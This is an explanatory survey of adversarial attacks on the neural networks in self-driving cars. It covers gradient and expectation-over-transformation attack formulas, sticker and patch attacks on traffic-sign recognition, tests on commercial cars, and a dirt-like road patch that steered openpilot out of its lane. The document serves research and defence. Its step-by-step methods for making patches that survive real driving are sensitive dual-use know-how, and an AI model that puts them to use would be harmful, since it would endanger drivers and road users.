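# How attackers exploit the probabilistic outputs of neural networks in self-driving cars

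## Where probability enters a self-driving car's decisions

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes according to what its software infers from cameras and other sensors. Deep neural networks (DNNs) do much of this inference. A DNN is a layered function with millions of parameters or more, which engineers fit to examples. It maps an input, such as a camera image, to numbers, such as a confidence of 0.83 that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, or a weight for each path a neighbouring car might take. Other software then turns these numbers into one movement of the wheel or pedals.

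An attacker who slightly shifts a network's output scores can sometimes change how the car moves. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines its subject as attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Calling the networks "probabilistic" can confuse two properties. Stochasticity is real randomness in a system, so that the same input can give different outputs. Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Many of the networks in a car give the same scores for the same image every time, so although their outputs look like probabilities, an attacker exploits their sensitivity rather than any randomness.

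### One camera frame, from lens to pedals

*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong et al., 2021) describes the usual chain of modules. A perception module interprets the sensor data, a planning module works out the car's path, and a control module sends commands to the actuators. Many designs add a prediction step before planning to forecast what other road users will do.

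One example is Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai that runs on production cars and requires the driver's constant attention. Its vision network processes a sequence of camera frames, and *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety* (2024) identifies two of its outputs as the ones that matter for control: estimates of where the car will be half a second later and of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

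The software filters the distance estimate before it reaches the speed controller. Zhong and colleagues traced the rule that combines camera and radar data in the version they studied. If the car is moving slowly and is close to something, the software uses the nearest radar reading. Otherwise, unless the camera network is more than 50% confident in a vehicle ahead, the software treats the road as empty, whatever the radar detects. In one simulated run, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 metres ahead. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera network's confidence was only 13.5%, so the car accelerated and hit the cyclist. The researchers found this failure without an attack, using a program they built to search for failures of this type. It found more than 150 across two fusion methods. An attacker who knew the rule could achieve as much by holding the camera network's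 confidence at 49% as by reducing it to zero.

The prediction stage estimates how likely nearby vehicles are to make particular moves. *Probability Estimation for Predicted-Occupancy Grids in Vehicle Safety Applications* (2025) gives each vehicle a few main hypotheses, such as following its lane, changing lane or turning right, and splits each into many variants, with large deviations less likely than small ones. In that method, expert-written rules set the probabilities of the main hypotheses, while in other systems a neural network learns them. A planner may then brake when the probability of another vehicle cutting in passes a threshold, or it may prepare only for the most likely future.

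The planner can also consider several possible actions for the car itself. *DriveMind* (2026) maintains weighted hypotheses about whether to go straight, stop, decelerate or change lane. In closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect its later sensor input, its driving score rose from 68.50 with a single interpretation to 81.37 with four hypotheses. Part of the gain may come from having more manoeuvres to choose from rather than from tracking several hypotheses.

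In the last stage, the controller turns the planned trajectory, a sequence of future positions, into steering, throttle and brake commands. It relies on the perceived distances and has no independent way to detect an error in them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on machines that act in the physical world, describes perception errors as propagating and growing through the later stages.

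### The same frame through an end-to-end network

End-to-end networks replace the chain with one model that maps raw sensor data directly to a planned action. *PRISM* (2026) describes a widely used example, VAD. The network converts images from several cameras into features laid out as a bird's-eye view, then encodes lanes, road boundaries and moving objects as separate learned vectors. Another vector represents the car itself. This vector interacts with the others, and the network derives the car's waypoints from it.

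VAD's training objective has a probabilistic form. For camera images *x* and the trajectory *y* recorded from a real drive, training minimises the average of −log p(*y* | *x*) to make the recorded trajectory as probable as possible given the images. When driving, the trained network works with deterministic point estimates and returns one set of waypoints, so probability enters only during training.

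Other designs make an explicit choice inside the network. In *GEMINUS* (2025), a router assigns each scene to a specialised sub-network, but a general-purpose sub-network takes over when the router's uncertainty is 0.5 or more. Of the thresholds tested, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, 0.5 gave the best driving score. Some recent planners score a fixed set of candidate trajectories and return the highest-scoring one. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks this step. DiffusionDrive, which *Map-World* (2025) lists among current designs, uses diffusion to refine a noisy starting point into a trajectory. If the software draws new noise for each run, the output varies even when the images are the same.

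A self-driving car turns probabilities into actions in one of three ways. It acts when a probability crosses a threshold, chooses the option with the highest probability, or picks an option at random, weighted by the probabilities.

### Softmax and the decision margin

The usual way to make raw scores look like probabilities is a function called softmax. Suppose a network gives action *i* the score *z*ᵢ, which engineers call a logit. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

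$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to 1. *ReAL-AD* (2025) prompts a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, for a similar list of probabilities, also summing to 1, for emergency braking, parking and taking no emergency action. The following invented example shows three candidate actions before and after an attacker slightly alters the image.

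| Candidate action | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 2.00 | 0.49 | 1.85 | 0.42 |
| Keep speed | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.95 | 0.47 |
| Brake hard | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Software that picks the action with the highest score slows down before the attack and keeps its speed afterwards. Its choice depends on the decision margin, the gap between the score of the chosen option and that of a rival. Here the attack moves the margin between slowing down and keeping speed from 0.20 to −0.10, and the choice changes when the margin passes zero. Softmax does not affect the choice, because it never alters the order of the scores. A threshold works in much the same way. If the car slows down whenever the probability of that action exceeds 0.45, the fall from 0.49 to 0.42 cancels the slowing. If the software instead draws an action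 at random according to the probabilities, the attack only makes slowing down less likely, from 49 times in 100 to 42.

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a prediction scored at 0.49 will be right 49% of the time. Its outputs sum to 1 for any input, even a photograph with no recognizable object. Engineers have to test separately for calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey whose contributors include staff of Volkswagen, BMW, Bosch and Continental, reports that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on data unlike their training examples. A safety rule that accepts any output above 0.9 therefore offers weak protection against an attacker who chooses the input.

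### Four things that "probabilistic" can mean

A network may count as probabilistic because it learned from a finite sample of data. Training fits its parameters to the recorded drives and leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely unchecked. An attacker can look for inputs that the recordings did not cover, or can tamper with the recordings themselves. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary test errors with errors found by an attacker, using a controlled image-classification problem with a known true boundary between classes. The ordinary errors fell close to that boundary, on images that people also find hard. The attacker's errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attacker was confined to images of the kind the data contained, 90% of those errors disappeared. The problem was artificial, but the result suggests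 that attackers find most of their errors on inputs unlike the training data.

"Probabilistic" may also mean that the network outputs scores. The attacker's most direct route is to push one of these scores across a threshold or past a competing score, as in the table above.

A forecasting network also outputs a probability distribution over possible futures, and an attacker tries to shift probability from one future to another. Another driver could do this by, for example, drifting slightly within his lane. If the drift raises the predicted chance of a cut-in, the self-driving car behind may brake for a manoeuvre that never happens.

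Finally, a system may draw random samples when it runs. An attacker outside the system normally cannot choose which sample is drawn, but can change the probabilities and try repeatedly. NIST lists tampering with source code, including the random number generator, among an attacker's possible capabilities, but this requires access to the software.

Only this last meaning involves randomness while the car is driving. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate variable, *Z*, for all the randomness in the car and its surroundings. The outcome of a test drive is *c*(*x*, *Z*), which equals 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. The tester chooses the conditions *x*, such as the shape of the road, but neither observes nor controls *Z*. An attacker can likewise choose *x* but cannot control *Z*.

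### Why an average failure rate says little under attack

Suppose two cars have the same failure rate in random testing, one scene in a million. The first car's failures come from *Z*, so every scene carries the same tiny chance of failure and an attacker gains nothing by choosing the scene. The second car's failures come from *x*, and one particular scene in the million causes a failure every time. An attacker who finds that scene and can set it up can make the second car fail on every attempt.

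Random testing takes a lot of driving even to estimate an average crash rate. Uesato and colleagues calculate that reasonable confidence in a rate below one crash per 100 million miles requires driving at least 100 million miles. They then measured how much faster a deliberate search finds failures, using a learned driver in the racing simulator TORCS and counting any collision with a wall as a failure. Choosing tracks at random took a median of 1,000 episodes to produce a crash, while a search guided by a second network took a median of 5. The second network had learned which tracks were dangerous from earlier, less skilled versions of the driver. Across the five drivers they tested, the guided search was a median of 198 times faster. They also state that if the failure probability of every track were known, the fastest possible search would repeat the most dangerous track until the car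 crashed.

The formal difference lies in what one averages over. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out three quantities, using a loss ℓ that grows as the model *m* gets the answer *y* more wrong:

- Expected risk is the average of ℓ(*m*(*x*), *y*) over ordinary inputs. Test accuracy is an estimate of this kind.
- Worst-case risk is the largest loss over every possible input, which nobody can compute for a realistic network.
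- Adversarial risk lies between them: for each ordinary input, take the largest loss within a small distance ε of it, then average those maxima.

An attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. If it fails, the network may be robust, or the search for an adversarial input may have been too weak. This is a persistent problem in the field. Uesato and colleagues used stronger searches to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero.

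### How many tiny changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to cause a wrong output. Puzzlingly, some of these changes are too faint for the human eye to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an explanation that needs only addition and multiplication.

As a simplified example, the earlier margin of 0.20 between slowing down and keeping speed could be a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. A standard digital image has 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by one level and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by one level. Each change lowers the margin by only about 0.00004, but all 10,000 together lower it by about 0.4,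 from 0.20 to about −0.20, and the car keeps its speed. In general, shifting *n* inputs by ε each in this way moves the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, the typical total is ε*m*√*n*, or 0.004 in this example, which is a hundredth of the chosen change and a fiftieth of the margin. For linear classifiers, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise must be about √*n* times as large as a chosen perturbation to change the answer, where *n* is the number of inputs. In a worked case with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds a factor of at least 15. The textbook *Mathematical theory of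 deep learning* (2024) states that a small chosen perturbation is enough to change the answer whenever the margin is small relative to the combined size of the weights.

In a linear model, the error rate under random noise also determines how far an image is from the nearest error. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a linear model with 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour image, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input. A typical noisy image lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original. If the model errs on 1% of such images, its nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, more than 20 times closer. At an error rate of one in a million, the distance is still only about 0.48. A model that rarely fails under random noise can therefore still fail very close to the original image,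 in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

DNNs are not linear, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that they behave as if they were. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they largely do, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. A fast attack based on that assumption made one network misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Ford and colleagues tested several image classifiers and found that the linear model's predictions were close for most test images. For one photograph of a panda, the linear model predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from the image, and a search found one at 0.189. Typical noisy versions of the photograph were 31.4 away.

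### Finding the perturbation

In a real network the weights are not there to be read off pixel by pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient: a list that gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step, shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

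$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right)$$

Here *x*ᵗ is the altered image after *t* steps, α is the step size, *L* is the loss and θ are the network's parameters. The set *S* holds the permitted changes, such as those that move no pixel by more than ε. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves each pixel by α in the harmful direction, and applies the projection Π, which brings any pixel beyond the limit back to it. Attackers often begin from a random point within the limit and restart several times in case one search gets stuck. They can also replace the loss with the decision margin and push it below zero, as Uesato and colleagues did in *Adversarial Risk*.

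Mądry and colleagues ran the gradient-based search from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only handwritten digits and small photographs, and rarer inputs with higher losses may still exist.

A perturbation tuned to one exact image is fragile on the road. The car approaches, the viewing angle and the light change, the camera adds noise, and the carefully chosen pixel values are gone. Expectation over transformations, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced, deals with this by optimising an average. The attacker writes down a distribution *T* of things that might happen to the image, such as rotation, rescaling, a change of lighting or the full rendering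 of a solid object, and looks for the altered version *x*′ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label across all the random views *t*. The second, weighted by λ, penalises visible difference *d* from the original. At each step the attacker draws a new batch of views, averages their gradients and uses the average to make the next change.

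Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat images under 1,000 random transformations each, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of views. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. Averaging over random variations also works when the randomness is inside the network, which limits what a defender can gain by adding noise there.

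### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Computing the gradients that PGD uses requires the network's parameters. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if he has little or none, and grey-box if he is somewhere in between. For example, someone who has read openpilot's public code knows the 50% rule, even if he doesn't have the vision network's parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and NIST says the main purpose of white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst adversary.

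An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the returned confidences, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. With scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by slightly changing all the pixels in random directions, comparing the results, and averaging over many trials. A transfer attack needs no queries, because the attacker designs the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), such transfer is well documented but partial, and it depends on how similar the two models are.

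A digital attack alters pixel values, so on a real car the attacker has to intercept the data between the camera and the network. Li and colleagues cite one design that does this before the operating system processes the camera data. A physical attack alters the scene and leaves the car untouched. It often uses an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers only one area but can change that area's appearance as much as the attacker likes. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes posters that resemble ordinary road surface and cause camera-based detectors to report objects that are not there. Physical attacks are harder to build because they have to keep working as the camera's view changes, but anyone with access to the roadside can place one.

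Attacks can also occur earlier, during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the finished network misbehaves. A backdoor is a form of data poisoning in which the network learns to associate a particular pattern with a wrong answer and performs normally until that pattern appears. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, so the attacker must also arrange for the pattern to appear in front of the car.

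## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

### The first sticker attacks

In 2017, researchers at four US universities made an image classifier misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it. Their paper was *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures. Their method later became known as RP2. SC Magazine's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self driving cars researchers report* gives a success rate of 100% for small stickers that looked like street art and two-thirds for stickers that looked like graffiti. The researchers tested a network that labels pictures of signs, which is only one part of a car's recognition system, although the magazine wrote that they had fooled "the vehicles".

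Other researchers changed how the pattern reaches the camera. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used lenticular printing, which shows different pictures from different angles, so a driver and a camera can see different signs. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, mounted a screen on a small robot car and displayed patches that made a second robot car detect a nearby pedestrian sign as a stop sign. Because a car may check each detection against lidar, a laser range sensor, they optimised the patch so that the false stop sign appeared where the real sign stood. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that, placed in front of real signs, changed the classifiers' output, often to "no vehicles".

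RP2 still works on ordinary classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two paper bars covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four classifiers misread photographs of the sign in 10 of 16 cases, and in 4 of 16 after a new form of training. The researchers took the photographs from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away, and a car at 35 mph covers 4.58 metres in about 0.3 seconds.

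Few researchers tried such attacks on a production car. The University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* describes one of the exceptions, a 2022 attack called FTE. In a test on one brand-new car, one pattern kept the car from detecting a 40 speed limit sign, and another made it misread the sign.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

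Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test of altered traffic signs on commercial cars. They described it in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and presented it at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they used and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, giving five combinations of car and sign type.

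Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks, which make a real sign undetectable, that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE. None of the three teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of frames (63.5% in the original paper), SIB in 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (originally 98.8%). Because the cars' own networks are secret, the researchers designed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two substitutes and five pairs of car and sign give 30 combinations.

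The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove each car past them at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, three times per combination. An attack counted as a success if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5 both succeeded in all three runs against C2's stop-sign recognition. The other 28 combinations never succeeded, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. FTE had the highest rate in those papers, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars.

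Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works in half of all approaches would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The low overall success rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

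The slow speed probably made the attack harder, because it gave the tested cars far more camera frames in which to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

### Spatial memorization

Wang, Xie and colleagues found another possible reason for the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign in every trial. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds. These cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that location. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

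The design makes sense for drivers because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and the car should keep it stored even if a passing truck blocks the sign. With this design, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, while an attack that fakes one, which researchers call an appearing attack, needs only a single detection.

Memorization cannot explain all the failures, because all six attacks on C1 failed even though it showed no sign of memorizing signs. Both successful attacks were against a car that does memorize them. The success rate was probably low partly because the attacks transferred poorly from the substitute detectors to the cars' own networks. The researchers could not determine why C2's stop-sign recognition was so much weaker than the rest. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may use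 an older network.

### Success per frame and success per approach

Most earlier papers reported the share of camera frames in which an attack worked. Wang, Xie and colleagues convert this into an estimate for a whole approach. Suppose the car can first detect the unaltered sign at distance *d*, travels at speed *v*, and needs time *t* to store a detection. It then has *d*/(*vt*) separate moments in which to store the sign. The researchers divide the road into *n* equal stretches and measure the per-frame success rate in each, *f*ᵢ. Their two metrics, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, are

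$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The exponent is the number of moments in each stretch. SysHA is the product of the probabilities that the sign stays hidden at each moment. SysAA is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that the fake sign goes undetected at each moment.

Suppose an approach has ten moments, with independent outcomes and the same success rate at each. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack with only a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. To succeed in half of all approaches, the hiding attack needs a success rate of about 93% at each moment, while the faking attack needs about 7%.

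An attack can also fail every time even if its average success rate over frames is well above zero. If an attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, its per-frame rate is 50%. A hiding attack with this record never succeeds, because the car detects and stores the sign in the near half, but a faking attack always succeeds, because the car stores the fake sign in the far half.

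The researchers applied SysHA to new outdoor measurements of the older attacks, taken in white-box tests on the detectors each attack was designed for. The table shows these results alongside those from the cars.

| Hiding attack | Combinations that worked on the cars | White-box success per frame | White-box success per approach (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
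| FTE | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked in all frames taken 25 to 30 metres from the sign but in only 10% of those taken 5 to 10 metres away.

SIB also has a faking version, and which version performs better depends on the metric. In white-box tests, the hiding version's per-frame success rate was about three times the faking version's, but its per-approach success rate was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the faking version. When the attacks were transferred to other detectors, the per-approach rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

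The percentages depend on *t*, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The cars stored a sign after it was displayed for one second, the shortest time the researchers tried, so the researchers averaged over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second, and over three speeds. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach contains about 45 moments if *t* is 0.05 seconds and about 2 if it is 1 second.

### Why real frames are not independent

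Multiplying the rates is correct only if the outcomes at different moments are independent. On a real road, consecutive frames show the same sticker in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. The small random differences between frames rarely change a deterministic network's output, so an attack that works in one frame will usually work in the next.

An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames can therefore succeed on anywhere from 0 to 90% of approaches, depending on when it fails. If it works in every kind of light but always fails over one particular tenth of the approach, the car stores the sign every time and the attack never succeeds. If it works at all distances on nine days out of ten and fails completely on the tenth, when the light is different, it succeeds on 90% of approaches. The 35% in the example above assumes that the moments are independent. For the faking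 attack with a rate of 10%, the range is 10% to 100%.

SysHA uses a separate rate for each stretch of road, so it accounts for differences between distances but not for conditions that affect the whole approach, such as the weather or the particular car. The results from the commercial cars suggest that these conditions matter, since every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Three runs in similar light are too few to measure how strongly the outcomes are linked.

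### Faked signs on commercial cars

Tests on production cars give some support to the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but which detectors classify as a chosen sign. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the display showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that was not there. The researchers recorded only what the cars displayed, so the result does not show that either car would have braked.

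Their pictures also transferred between networks better than earlier pictures did. The older SIB faking pattern worked in 98.6% of simulated images on the detector it was designed for, but its average across eight detectors was 17.0%, compared with 82.7% for the new method. Better transfer may explain the success on commercial cars as much as memorization does, and no one has tested hiding and faking attacks of equal quality on the same cars.

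People are less likely to make the same mistake. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% took one of the new pictures for a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary stop sign. Without the text, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, while the detector still reported one in 82% of images. Removing the shape or the colour affected the detector more than removing the text did. Together, these results suggest that the detector relies less on the word "STOP" than people do.

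Ma and colleagues then tested whether a simulated car would stop for the fakes. It stopped in all ten runs with the new pictures and in none with the older ones. It recognised the SIB pattern only at short range, too late to affect its driving, so a single detection is enough only if it comes early.

### Detection accuracy and driving safety

A car can misread many objects and still drive safely if the errors do not affect its path. Zhang, Lou and colleagues measured this for obstacles rather than signs in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). They ran two detectors on 600 recorded scenes, passed the detected objects to a motion planner, and checked whether the planned path avoided collisions. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that do not exist.

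A faint perturbation of the whole image reduced the average precision of one detector, DSGN, from 70.94% to 21.99% for the easiest objects, and a stronger one reduced it almost to zero. But the stronger perturbation raised the collision rate for a change to the right lane only from 1.7% to 3.6%. Most of the false objects appeared beside the road, where the car did not need to drive. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the varied texture there made false objects easier to create than they were on plain asphalt. When they covered the roadside with road texture in example scenes, the false objects disappeared.

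A small patch had the opposite effect on the other detector, Stereo R-CNN. When the researchers placed it in the part of the image the car was heading towards, average precision for moderately difficult objects fell only from 38.20% to 35.23%, but the share of scenes with a safe path straight ahead fell from 95.3% to 54.7% because the false object blocked the way.

Most of that fall came from scenes in which the planner found no path. The collision rate among the paths it did find rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. A car without a path might stop, which is different from a collision but can be dangerous on a fast road. The test was also open-loop, so the planner could not correct its path as the scene developed.

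Later studies used closed-loop simulations to test attacks that hide stop signs from the car. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, reports that the RP2 and SIB attacks caused no stop-sign violations at any speed tested, and that a third attack worked only at 10 mph. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how often several attacks on printed signs succeeded per frame outdoors, then used the results in a driving simulation. The best attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

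Most of that per-frame success came at distances where it made little difference. Beyond about 20 metres, this detector could not find even an unaltered sign, so the attack's success rate there was 100% regardless of the alterations. At shorter distances, the car detected the sign often enough to begin tracking it before reaching its braking distance, the last point from which it could stop in time.

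Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around that distance. Earlier attackers had used expectation over transformations, the averaging method described above, and treated every apparent size of the sign as equally likely. A sign's width in the image, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames showing it at about that width is proportional to 1/*s*². The car's camera therefore captures four times as many frames with the sign about 50 pixels wide as with it about 100 pixels wide. The researchers weighted the sizes by this frequency and ignored distances too short for the car to stop or too long for it to detect the sign.

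In the range that mattered, RP2's per-frame success rose from 33.1% to 84.6%, and the simulated car ran the stop sign in every trial at 25 mph. Against a newer detector, the redesigned FTE attack made the car run the sign in 80% of trials at 30 mph and all trials at 35 mph, but only 10% at 25 mph, where the shorter braking distance gave the car more time to detect the sign. These were white-box attacks, so the results do not show that the new versions would work on a commercial car.

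The simulation also dropped detections at random at the measured rates, which treats frames as independent. This probably made hiding a sign look harder than it is. The tracking software discards a sign only after a set number of consecutive misses, 5 in one configuration and 40 in another. If each frame has an independent 70% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all of 5 given consecutive frames is 17%, and for 40 frames it is less than one in a million. Real misses come in clusters, so long runs of them are more common.

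*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a main reason for testing attacks on moving hardware. *ReasonBreak* (2026) also found that errors measured on recordings do not fully capture the effect on safety in closed-loop driving.

Ismail (2026) argues in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car that runs a stop sign would still detect cross traffic and brake to avoid a crash. This is plausible for cars that control their own brakes, but only if the car detects the other vehicle in time. In a car that only displays signs to a driver, the driver would also have to miss the stop sign for the car to run it.

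### Use on public roads

Searches found no documented case of malicious use of adversarial signs on public roads. The nearest reports involve ordinary objects. Vezess' *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024), an article on a Hungarian car website, describes an influencer in Los Angeles who stood at the roadside in a stop-sign T-shirt to trick Waymo's driverless taxis. Vezess took his video as evidence that the cars are not ready for false signs and suggested that a shirt showing a 90 km/h limit might make one speed near a school, but it reported no test of this.

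Residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta put a children's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep out empty Waymo cars, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*. Eight cars then got stuck trying to turn around. The residents meant the sign as an obstacle, and the article does not establish whether the cars' software read it as a traffic sign.

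## Lane keeping, and attacks on the network's own confidence

### How a road patch steers the car

A lane-keeping system estimates the lane from road markings in every camera frame and steers by each estimate, whereas a traffic sign matters to a car for only a few seconds. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked one with an adversarial patch that looks like dirt on the road. Their preliminary version made the car leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. Their full study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), reports a collision rate of 100% in different scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking. *SecureNN*, a summary of the wider research project, reports a success rate above 97.5% in less than a second.

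The attack targeted openpilot, and *WIP* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) traced it through the software. The network of that time combined the current frame with a memory of earlier ones. For each lane line, it returned a confidence that the line was there and 192 points, each with a mean position and a standard deviation. It also returned a predicted path for the car. The planner averaged the left line, the right line and the predicted path, using the confidences as weights, so the car aimed for the middle of the lane when confidence in the lines was high and mostly followed the predicted path when it was low.

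To design the patch, the attacker drives the same model of car along the chosen road, records the camera images and steering angles, and searches for the grey pattern that pushes the car furthest off course. Each steering error changes what the camera sees next, so the attacker also simulates the car's motion and recalculates the camera's view as the simulated car drifts.

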